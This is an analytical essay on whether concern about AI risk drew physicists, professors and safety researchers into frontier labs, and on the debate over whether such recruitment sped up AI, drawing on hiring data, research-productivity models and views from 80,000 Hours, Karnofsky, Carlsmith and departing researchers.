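Some people at the comparison companies are also motivated by safety concerns. According to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), the Berkeley professor Anca Dragan made clear when she joined Google DeepMind that she needed the data, computing power and budget for frontier safety research. Elon Musk's xAI is also a doubtful comparison, because Musk was funding AI safety research in 2015. Trading firms are a cleaner comparison, although some effective altruists have worked in finance to give away much of their pay.

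### The professors who left in 2026

In a rough count, *The Atlantic* found at least 80 current or former professors working at four leading AI companies, 爱范儿 reported in July 2026. That figure includes everyone working there, not just those who left universities that year. The best earlier count, by the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, found that 211 AI professors left North American universities between 2004 and 2018, or about 14 a year. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups, according to the Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two*.

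张 repeats a list of four professors who had joined leading AI labs by July 2026. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of Illinois went to Meta, Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to Google DeepMind on leave, and Maissam Barkeshli went to Anthropic. Three of the four chose companies that were not founded with a focus on AI safety, but the list is too short, and the people on it too well known, to establish a general pattern.

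Anthropic attracted other professors that year, including several from outside computer science. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) names Jelani Nelson, who led Berkeley's computer science division, and the economists Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of Virginia. Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026) adds Ben Levinstein, a philosopher working on decision theory and AI who had been on leave at Anthropic and decided not to return to Illinois.

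Economists and philosophers count towards the frontier workforce only if they do technical work. According to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, Google and Anthropic hired three leading economics professors to study AI's effect on jobs. The professors will produce research for decision-makers in government and business. Public worry about AI helped create these posts, but worry about unemployment is different from the AI risk argument.

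Some professors may also return. Jones and his colleague Andrew Hall were to be away from Stanford's business school for the year, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). But Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI labs to stay there. He told reporters it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and go back to working with graduate students on limited equipment, 张 reports.

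Most public explanations for the departures concern resources and money. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, mentioned computing power, data and the prospect of share sales. According to a second-hand report in 新智元, Amodei warned Anthropic's staff that more and more people were coming for the money rather than the mission. If the report is accurate, the head of a lab founded over safety concerns thought the proportion of recruits who shared its purpose was falling.

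Concern about AI's effects can also keep academics out of the labs. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that if the labs keep drawing professors and students away from universities, society may lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. Counts of academics who leave universities for the labs omit those who decline to go for this reason.

The professors account for very little of the labs' growth. If all 80 had joined OpenAI or Anthropic, they would have made up less than 1% of the two companies' combined staff in 2026. More than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI alone, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Many of them probably do much the same work as before, and their moves can be explained without fears of catastrophe.

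### The part that safety concerns could explain

Safety concerns could explain why some people joined OpenAI or Anthropic from outside the frontier labs, and why some safety researchers joined other labs. The case is strongest for people such as Nick Joseph, who says the argument about AI risk led him to change fields. It is weaker for the physicists whom Anthropic's founders recruited, because many would have suited Google equally well and may have wanted to leave physics anyway.

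Until about 2021, the people who had moved into AI because of safety concerns were a tiny group compared with the whole AI industry. Even if OpenAI had reached the 200 staff that Sutskever planned for January 2020, and all of them had entered AI for that reason, along with the 24 technical staff in Andy Jones's survey of Anthropic, they would have equalled only 1% of the 22,500 AI researchers in American industry. But the frontier workforce was far smaller, so the same people could have been a large share of it.

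The detailed employment data end in 2021, before the labs grew from hundreds of staff to thousands. Publication records and career profiles could show each recruit's earlier field and which lab they joined, but not why they chose AI. A physicist who joined Anthropic for the pay would look the same in these records as one who joined out of fear of what AI might do.

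## How much a newcomer from another field contributes

Even an exact count of the physicists at Anthropic would not show how much they contributed to its models. A newcomer might take years to catch up with people trained in machine learning, or might overtake them within months. An extra researcher from any field may also add little if the lab already employs thousands or has too few chips for everyone's experiments.

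### The case for generalists

In his conversation with Midha, Dario Amodei argued for talented generalists by contrasting AI with biology. Biologists have accumulated so much knowledge that someone six months into the subject is very unlikely to do Nobel-winning work. He thought that in a field as young and fast-moving as AI, knowing a lot about earlier methods could even be a disadvantage.

Anthropic's unpublished statistics on its physicists cover only the people the company chose to hire. If the statistics are as good as Amodei suggested, that might be because Anthropic is good at picking people, rather than because physicists learn quickly. A fairer test would compare physicists and computer scientists who did equally well in the same interviews and then took similar jobs.

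Amodei's own start at Baidu fits his argument. He told Fridman that everyone was saying the field still lacked the algorithms it needed, and he attributed his decision to try scaling instead to something like "beginner's luck". But he also said Ilya Sutskever may have been the first to believe in scaling, and he mentioned a similar argument by Rich Sutton. Both men had spent years in machine learning, so a person didn't have to be new to the field to see the case for scaling.

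Insiders report short training times. Jones estimated that someone who already knows multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability needs the equivalent of a few months' full-time work to learn machine learning. People without the mathematics need longer, and he found it harder to predict how long. Physicists know all three subjects, but Jones was estimating only the time until machine learning stops being the main obstacle to getting hired as an engineer, which is much less than leading research requires.

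Programming can be a bigger obstacle. A speaker with a physics background who joined Google warns, in slides hosted by Berkeley Lab, that most physicists fail the company's coding interview. The speaker spent three months preparing for it.

### The pivot penalty

Across science as a whole, researchers who move away from their earlier work usually have less impact. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured the distance of each move by looking at which journals a paper cites. They compared these with the journals that the same author's papers had cited over the previous three years:

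**pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)**

Here a and b are lists of how often the new paper and the earlier papers cite each journal. The pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals as the earlier papers in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. Suppose Marta's string theory papers cited only one physics journal. If a quarter of her next paper's citations were to that journal and the rest were to one machine-learning journal, its pivot size would be about 0.68.

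The study covered 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020 and counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. For papers published in 2010, the chance of a hit fell from about 9% at a pivot size of 0 to about 2% at a pivot size of 1. Researchers who moved from one of the study's 22 broad fields to another were about 40% less likely to write a hit.

Weaker researchers might be more likely to move, so Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author. The penalty shrank by about a third in one sample and by almost half in another, but did not disappear. It also appeared in the first three years of a career, so Marta would not necessarily avoid it by being young. Papers with larger teams and papers with new co-authors tended to have higher impact, but the penalty persisted in both groups.

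Retractions provided a better test of cause and effect. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who have relied on it have a reason to change direction that has little to do with their own ability. Hill and colleagues followed 18,505 authors who had cited a retracted paper at least twice. After the retraction, these authors made larger pivots than a comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. But they were leaving discredited research, whereas most physicists who entered AI were attracted to the new field.

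COVID-19 research is closer to the young, fast-moving field Amodei describes. Larger pivots went with lower expected impact in about 90% of fields among 2020 papers on other subjects, but in only about 60% of fields among COVID papers. Some of that difference may be chance, because many fields produced few COVID papers. The penalty also still appeared when Hill and colleagues analysed COVID research as a whole. The result suggests that newcomers to a young field are at a less consistent disadvantage, which is a weaker claim than Amodei's.

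Computing is a partial exception. Larger pivots went with slightly higher impact in distributed computing, computer hardware and a small miscellaneous category, but with lower impact in the larger computer science fields, as usual. The exceptions may arise because databases record each year's conference as a new journal, so a computer scientist who keeps citing the same conference can seem to have changed direction. The same problem makes the measure less reliable for machine learning.

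Amodei's argument can be right even if the pivot penalty is real. Suppose a typical machine-learning specialist has a 5% chance of writing a hit paper, and an exceptional physicist has a 10% chance in physics. If the physicist loses 40% of that by moving, she still has a 6% chance in AI. A lab that recruits the best people from a whole discipline can gain from hiring them, even though each would have had more impact by staying in their own field. Citations are also a poor measure of what a frontier lab wants, since someone who makes training cheaper may never publish the method.

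### Newcomers to language models

Studies of newcomers to machine learning show more about what they work on than how well they do. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) examined 16,979 papers about language models. In 2023, half of the first authors had no earlier paper on language processing, up from 41% the year before. Of those 2,746 newcomers, 57% had published in another field, most often computer vision or general machine learning. They tended to apply language models to problems in their home fields, while experienced authors did more to improve, understand and evaluate the models.

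Most of these newcomers were therefore doing different work from a physicist who joins Anthropic to train Claude. Such a physicist may also be missing from the data, because large technology companies were publishing less. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta accounted for 19.3% of the papers before 2023 and 13.0% in 2023.

There is reason to expect outsiders to have unusual ideas. *Adapting to LLMs* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which carpenters, roofers and inline skaters tried to improve safety equipment for their own activity and for the others'. Each group produced more novel solutions for the activities it did not practise. But a lab needs more than novelty, and the outsiders in the paper's own study were mostly scientists who used language models in subjects such as medicine, rather than people who built them.

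### Why 5% more researchers bring less than 5% more progress

Even if newcomers were exactly as productive as existing staff, 5% more researchers would probably speed up research by less than 5%. Economists often describe this with the formula

**rate of progress ∝ L^λ**

where L is the number of researchers and λ (lambda) is usually between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.5, 5% more researchers raise the rate of progress by a factor of 1.05^0.5, or about 2.5%. Doubling the number of researchers raises it by 41%. The gains diminish because people duplicate one another's experiments, spend more time coordinating and move on to less promising projects. If newcomers were also only 60% as productive as specialists, 5% more people would amount to 3% more research labour, and the gain would fall to about 1.5%.

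The value of λ at frontier labs is uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include it in their model as a "parallelization penalty" but do not estimate it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate a related quantity, the extent to which research effort eventually raises *algorithmic efficiency*. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a lab can train an equally capable model with half the computing power.

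In their calculation, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. This implies that a permanent 1% increase in effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient than they would otherwise be. A λ of 0.5 fits this result, but so does a λ of 1 if new ideas become harder to find twice as fast. The result is uncertain, because one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has efficiency growing tenfold each year, which would raise the eventual gain from 1% more effort to about 2%.

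### The limit set by computing power

The simple formula leaves out chips, which amounts to assuming that each new researcher gets as much computing power as the existing ones have. If the lab hires people without buying more chips, new and existing researchers have to share the chips it already has.

Cunningham and colleagues use a standard economic result to separate the contribution of people from that of computing power. If a company spends efficiently, the share of its costs that goes to an input equals the percentage by which 1% more of that input would raise output. Otherwise the company could produce more by moving money between inputs. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay accounts for about a third of the cost of training models. On that figure, 5% more researchers with no extra chips would raise research effort by about 1.6%. With a λ of 0.5 applied to the combined effort,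 progress would speed up by about 0.8%.

An extra researcher might partly make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments or testing ideas on smaller models. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labs can substitute researchers for chips. They collected figures on staff, pay and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how the labs' mix of people and chips changed as computing became cheaper relative to pay.

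Whitfill and Wu estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, the percentage change in the ratio of computing power to staff when their relative price changes by 1%. A value well above 1 means people can readily replace chips, and a value of 0 means extra people are useless without more chips. They got 2.58 when they measured computing power directly. When they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest model, they got −0.10, which was not statistically distinguishable from 0.

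The results differ because each calculation defines the price of research differently. A unit of computing power became much cheaper relative to a researcher's time, but frontier models grew so fast that each full-sized experiment became more expensive. Which calculation is more accurate depends on how much a lab can learn from small models. The scaling-law papers suggest that it can learn a lot about loss, though some problems may appear only at full size.

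The data are also limited to 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A constant error in the assumed ratio would not matter much, but both results could be wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

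### What one more person adds in late 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the work that a newly trained physicist might once have done. Anthropic reported in its October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed at the company in September. In a September post about the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

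According to the filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But code is only part of research, and people reported far smaller productivity gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of roughly 4 times in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in the year.

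If AI replaces human researchers, each extra person matters less. Suppose people lead 74% of the work and Claude leads the rest, and that one can fully substitute for the other. Then 5% more people would raise total research labour by 3.7%. With a λ of 0.5 and enough chips for everyone, progress would speed up by about 1.8% instead of 2.5%. If Claude's share rose to 90%, the speedup would be about 0.25%.

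The result is different if some tasks still need a person. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so doing one very well can't make up for neglecting another. The share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. Suppose a project takes Marta ten weeks, nine for programming and one for deciding what to test and interpreting the results. If Claude does the programming almost instantly, she can complete nearly ten times as many projects. One more person like her then adds far more than before, provided the lab has enough chips to run all those experiments. That person's contribution falls sharply once AI can also decide what to test.

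Both effects were probably present in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues collected evidence that models from earlier in the year generally beat people at optimisation problems that took people 8 to 40 hours, but often failed at complex debugging. Anthropic was still hiring quickly and spending more on each employee, which suggests it did not regard people as nearly redundant. AI models doing research also needed chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by its internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

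A person's contribution can also have a larger effect when AI helps with research, because a better model speeds up work on the next one. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that this feedback would sustain an acceleration by itself if a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate was 9% and rising. At 9%, the feedback is 0.6 times as strong as it would need to be, so it eventually multiplies each gain by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. On the earlier assumptions, 5% more researchers would then make algorithms about 4% more efficient in the long run, compared with 1.6% without the feedback.

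AI may also change which newcomers are useful. If Claude writes the code, a physicist who struggles with coding interviews is less limited by being a mediocre programmer. She can still add judgement about which experiments are worth running, but Jones's few months of study may not be enough to acquire it.

### Early and late arrivals

Under the formula, researchers who join early contribute much more than those who join later. With a λ of 0.5, one more researcher speeds up a lab of 50, roughly OpenAI's size in mid-2017, by 1%, and a lab of 5,000 by 0.01%. The larger lab makes faster progress, so the absolute difference is less than hundredfold, but the early researcher still adds ten times as much.

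Amodei's reasoning supports the same conclusion. In 2018 nobody had spent ten years training large language models, so a physicist had little to catch up on. By 2026 frontier labs employed many people with years of experience, and AI looked a little more like biology. A physicist who arrived then was competing with Claude and with specialists who had learned things the labs never published.

Early arrivals may also have found easier problems. Lu and colleagues tracked new ideas in computer science by counting each noun that became established in paper abstracts as an idea. New ideas surged after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and became less common after each surge. The number of ideas in active use also fell below its expected ceiling at the end of each cycle, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. A noun is a crude stand-in for an idea, and the data since 2022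 cover too few years to tell whether the same thing is happening again. Lu and colleagues did not measure whether people who moved into AI early had more impact than those who came later.

If a discovery is easy, other people can make it too, so much of what an early physicist contributed may have been to produce a result some months sooner, as with the scaling laws. The same applies to a late arrival, because Claude or one of several thousand colleagues may soon have the same idea. The early physicists probably mattered more per person, mainly because there were so few other people to do the work.

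## The dispute over whether recruiting through AI risk sped up AI

If the earliest recruits mattered most, the people who spread the AI risk argument may have sped up the technology they feared. Some members of the AI safety movement make this criticism themselves. Others, who work at frontier labs or advise people to apply to them, think the movement has done more good than harm. Both sides rely partly on judgement. Several of the people involved have seen the labs or the recruiting firsthand, but many also have a job, shares or past advice to defend.

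### The charge

Critics argue that ideas about AI risk contributed to the founding of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and later drew in some of the people who built GPT-3 and its successors. Competitors then copied those models. On this view, the AI safety movement brought dangerous AI closer and left less time to prepare for it.

How much OpenAI sped up AI depends on what its competitors would have done without it. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book about OpenAI that Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer, when most researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some wanted to scale up more gradually. At Google, the head of research, Jeff Dean, urged his division to combine its separate efforts into one giant model, but the company's leaders held back until ChatGPT alarmed them.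 Staff who changed companies also spread ideas. Geoffrey Irving, who had been a research lead in safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there arguing for larger language models.

Hao's reporting suggests that the absence of OpenAI would have caused a longer delay than the loss of the four physicists, for which the earlier suggestion was several months to a year and a half. But Google and Microsoft were building larger models before GPT-3 appeared. Hao also reports that Sutskever, Brockman and Altman had their own reasons for backing Amodei's plan, such as raising OpenAI's profile. Concern about AI risk therefore explains only part of the decision to build GPT-3.

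Remmelt Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, extended the charge to safety researchers at the labs. Ellen argued that methods for inspecting and controlling models also make them easier to sell, that competition lets managers move safety staff onto products, and that a visible safety team helps a lab recruit idealistic people for capabilities work. If so, hiring one safety researcher could add more than one person to the frontier workforce, even if that researcher never makes a model more capable.

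Ellen gave no figures for any of this. One supporting claim, that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend time on Gemini, was hearsay that Ellen could not confirm. Ellen writes as a campaigner against the labs and hopes that whistleblowers will supply evidence for lawsuits against them.

### How large the effect was

Some people who worry about AI risk think one more recruit barely matters. An anonymous expert made this case in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a survey about whether such people should take jobs that advance capabilities. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would enlarge the field by only one part in 6,000.

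That comparison is wrong for an early frontier lab, where one more person added about 4% to a technical staff of 24. It is fairer for recent recruits, who join labs with thousands of employees. The expert also warned that the argument doesn't apply to large labs or funders. By the same reasoning, it doesn't apply to an organisation that advises many people at once.

Karnofsky made a bolder version of the expert's claim when he predicted that progress would slow only slightly without people who share his fears. He told Wiblin that the remaining competitors would "snap up all the investment and capital and a lot of the talent". In the hiring model, this means that others would fill most of the posts. But he was speaking in July 2025, when many companies already wanted to build frontier models. We can't infer from his answer what would have happened in 2019, when far fewer people were willing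 to pay for one.

Defenders of the movement also object to counting only the harm it did. They argue that if it deserves blame for the labs, it also deserves credit for the field that studies catastrophic risks from AI. It also gave some people a public record of worrying about those risks long before AI was so profitable. Without the movement, they think, the world would have reached dangerous AI somewhat later but understood it less. It is fair to count both the benefits and the harm, but doing so doesn't show which is greater. Some critics accept that both count, and judge each programme by where it sends people. They object to programmes that send people where the incentives favour building more powerful AI, and support those that help the public understand the danger.

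The claim that recruiting through AI risk sped up AI is weaker for recruitment today. Investors and students now have many other reasons to be interested in AI, so another course on AI risk adds proportionally far more to safety research than to capabilities work. Most of the people trained by MATS whose careers were tracked stayed in safety, which fits this view.

Another defence is that slower progress could be more dangerous. In its 2023 review of lab jobs, 80,000 Hours suggested that computing power might keep growing while AI research slowed. Progress would then be more abrupt later, giving society less time to adapt. Ellen replied that the supply of chips doesn't grow independently of AI development, because AI labs had been buying chips faster than Nvidia could make them. If the labs' orders pay for new chip production, slower AI development would also mean fewer chips, and the defence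 is much weaker.

### Whether someone else would do the work

A commenter under Ellen's post argued that when a safety-minded person turns down a lab job, someone less skilled and less worried takes it and does the work anyway. A safety-minded engineer in that job might persuade colleagues to be more careful or speak out about a danger, so the commenter thought that even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking.

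Ellen answered that people should think about this choice as a community. If effective altruist organisations stopped recommending lab jobs, many people would notice that something was wrong and might begin to restrict the work. Ellen would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people join the AGI labs". Ellen was imagining a whole movement refusing lab jobs, rather than the one person the commenter had in mind. A lab may easily replace any one recruit but not all of them, as with the fifty physicists in the hiring model.

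80,000 Hours doesn't accept the commenter's defence either, although it recommends some lab jobs. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially revised in 2024) argues that a job offer is evidence that the recipient would do the work better than the runner-up, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent. If recruits are hard to replace, the case for sending the labs good safety researchers is stronger, but hiring a good capabilities researcher also speeds up AI.

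Several software engineers have asked another adviser whether to work at a frontier lab, and the adviser has always said no. The adviser thinks that most safety work at the labs helps them build larger models or gives them an excuse to, and that new recruits are too junior to change a company's direction. The adviser also argues that anyone good enough for a lab to hire as a machine-learning researcher could probably do good research elsewhere. The adviser accepts that a recruit might be no better than the person the lab would otherwise hire, and so might not speed up its work, but wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on that.

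If every worried engineer followed this advice, the labs might lose some capabilities staff, but they would also lose most of the people inclined to object. The adviser thinks those people have little influence anyway. Many who remained at OpenAI could raise only a limited number of objections without hurting their professional standing, and others had left because they lacked support.

### Why Karnofsky and Carlsmith favour some lab jobs

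Karnofsky thinks people who call lab work unethical wrongly picture a race among companies that would all like to slow down but dare not do so alone. He told Wiblin that in such a race he would agree that each participant was part of the problem. But he thinks too many of Anthropic's competitors don't believe in the danger or don't care about it. If Anthropic withdrew, he expects they would celebrate and find it easier to recruit.

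He also thinks a competitive lab can do things that a charity cannot. His model is a farm animal welfare campaign that Open Philanthropy funded while he worked there. Campaigners asked companies to buy only cage-free eggs, and many agreed quickly because the change was cheap. He hopes a frontier lab can find safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy. 80,000 Hours gives the possible example of Anthropic's 2023 policy for managing the dangers of more capable models, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies within about a year. The timing is consistent with imitation, though all three companies also faced public pressure to show they were careful.

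Karnofsky rated humanity's handling of AI "probably pretty close to a 0" out of ten. A few years earlier, he had doubted that a lab could stay competitive and still prioritize safety. In 2025 he thought Anthropic was doing both, but warned that this might not last. He also said that not everyone who wanted to work on AI safety should go there. Karnofsky has a stake in Anthropic, so his concession that safety-motivated people add to capabilities talent is more credible than his praise for the company.

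In his essay about joining Anthropic, Carlsmith conceded that the company's researchers had played a meaningful role in speeding up capabilities, and gave Dario Amodei's work on early GPT models as an example. He also gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future, and said that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any of these companies to continue.

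He still believed Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study dangerous behaviour in the most advanced models, publish what it finds and support regulation. He felt worse about a world without it. But he was less certain than he would have liked, and warned that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Anthropic has added little to the frontier workforce if most of them would be training models at OpenAI, but much more if they would be professors or doing independent safety research.

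Carlsmith thinks a company's overall effect doesn't settle whether any one person should work there. In his view, a safety researcher can do good inside a harmful company, and he would leave if he decided that joining was a mistake. The only workable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else will do it anyway. Altman made a similar argument to Musk in 2015, but Carlsmith, unlike Altman then, also wants governments or agreements to stop everyone. Carlsmith showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publication. He wrote it before he started the job, so his reasons reflect what he hoped to find there. They would be more informative after he had spent a few years at the company.

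### How 80,000 Hours' advice changed

80,000 Hours approached 22 people for its anonymous survey, all of whom it considered especially well informed and knew to have a range of views. Eleven answered. Roughly four favoured at least some capabilities jobs, three strongly opposed most of them, and the other four gave more conditional answers. Anonymity let the experts write frankly, but it also hid whether any of them worked for a lab. With so few replies from unidentified people, the survey is useful for learning the arguments but not for estimating how common each opinion is.

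One opponent compared AI companies to people pulling an asteroid towards Earth, hoping to make money from it. Another opponent thought the best researchers had twice the usual reason to choose safety, because each would both speed up safety work and withhold talent from capabilities. One expert in favour wrote that junior staff would probably gain more from the training than they would contribute to capabilities. Another valued people who could build trust between the large labs, so that the labs might agree on rules and keep reckless newcomers out.

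The most useful distinction was between types of work. One expert thought that making the training of large models more efficient was especially likely to bring AGI forward. Nick Joseph did that kind of work at Anthropic. On this view, a recruit who moved from safety to efficient training could do more harm than a much larger group building ordinary products. Another expert feared that newcomers would make friends at a lab and gradually come to think the danger was exaggerated, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them before they joined.

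80,000 Hours used these answers in its June 2023 review, which concluded "it's complicated". The organisation considered work that broadly advances AI capabilities probably harmful, but was willing to recommend some capabilities jobs, especially to junior people who would learn useful skills. It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed reasonably inclined towards safety. A commenter replied that the question was becoming like asking whether to work for a leading oil company. The review's author called this a poor comparison, because a careful AI project might greatly reduce the danger to humanity.

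Ellen complained that the 80,000 Hours job board advertised jobs in IT support and product engineering at the labs as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings Ellen had flagged. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 review, defended the others, arguing that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some readers. *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, July 2024) called OpenAI manipulative and reckless and asked the organisation to stop listing any OpenAI jobs. The board's manager replied that it now listed only information-security and direct safety roles at OpenAI.

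In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) wrote that 80,000 Hours had revised its review because recent events had made the organisation more worried about jobs at these companies. OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Altman, several senior safety staff had resigned, and the company had used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. The new version advised most readers to avoid jobs whose main effect was to speed up AI, and to be financially and psychologically ready to quit. But its verdict was still "it's complicated", and 80,000 Hours has not substantially revised the review since August 2024.

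80,000 Hours has since moved its job board further towards AI. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager announced that it would no longer list mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The manager called AI an "all-hands-on-deck situation" and expected experienced people to do more good working on it. Skills such as operations and communications transfer easily between causes, so the change could bring in people who would never have considered AI. It could also enlarge the frontier workforce, but only to the extent that these people join labs instead of charities, governments or research institutes.

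80,000 Hours has financial ties to one side of the dispute. It discloses that Karnofsky co-founded its largest funder and that his wife owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't make its advice wrong, and it criticises OpenAI at length, but an adviser without them might have been readier to say no.

### People who joined and then quit

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he had worked on pre-training and announced he was leaving the industry. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

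Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, but he stayed at the company. Because his admission embarrassed his employer, it is strong evidence that some senior staff sincerely believe the AI risk argument. It doesn't show whether the argument brought him or Coxon into AI.

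Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, so his warning was mainly about what racing would lead it to do later. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That publicity might discourage some applicants and attract others.

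The hiring model can also estimate the effect of someone like Coxon leaving the industry. With the elasticities used earlier, each departure from frontier work would reduce the workforce by about two-thirds of a job on average, because the labs replace some of the people who leave. The effect of a resignation over safety also depends on where the person goes next. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI partly over safety, but they enlarged the frontier workforce by starting a large competitor.

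### What is in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about facts. Critics and defenders differ on how many recruits would otherwise have stayed out of frontier labs, how long competitors would have taken to build a model like GPT-3, and how many recruits do safety work. Better hiring records could narrow the first, and internal documents from Google and Microsoft might narrow the second.

The third is difficult because the labs' overall staffing is weak evidence about which jobs are taken by people who came because of AI risk. 80,000 Hours thinks the overwhelming majority of lab jobs speed up AI. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found a fast increase in openings to sell and deploy the labs' products. Hiring more salespeople would lower the share of staff who work on safety, but that lower share wouldn't show whether safety-motivated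 physicists end up in interpretability or pre-training.

Even if people agreed on those facts, the overall effect would be uncertain. Suppose dangerous AI would have arrived in ten years without the movement's recruiting, but arrives in nine with it. If recruiting also increased the number of safety researchers by half throughout those nine years, they would do 13.5 years' worth of research at the old rate instead of ten. An increase of just over 11% would make up for the lost year. But one of the anonymous experts argued that some problems take years no matter how many people work on them, and extra researchers would not make up for lost time on those.

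Other disagreements are about values, and hiring records could not resolve them. 80,000 Hours sees a strong moral case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it in your place. The commenter who favoured capabilities jobs cared mainly about who would otherwise hold the post. Coxon and Carlsmith agreed that private companies should not be gambling with everyone's lives in this way, and neither thought the labs' safety work was adequate. Coxon decided he could no longer take part, while Carlsmith thought he might do more good inside a lab.
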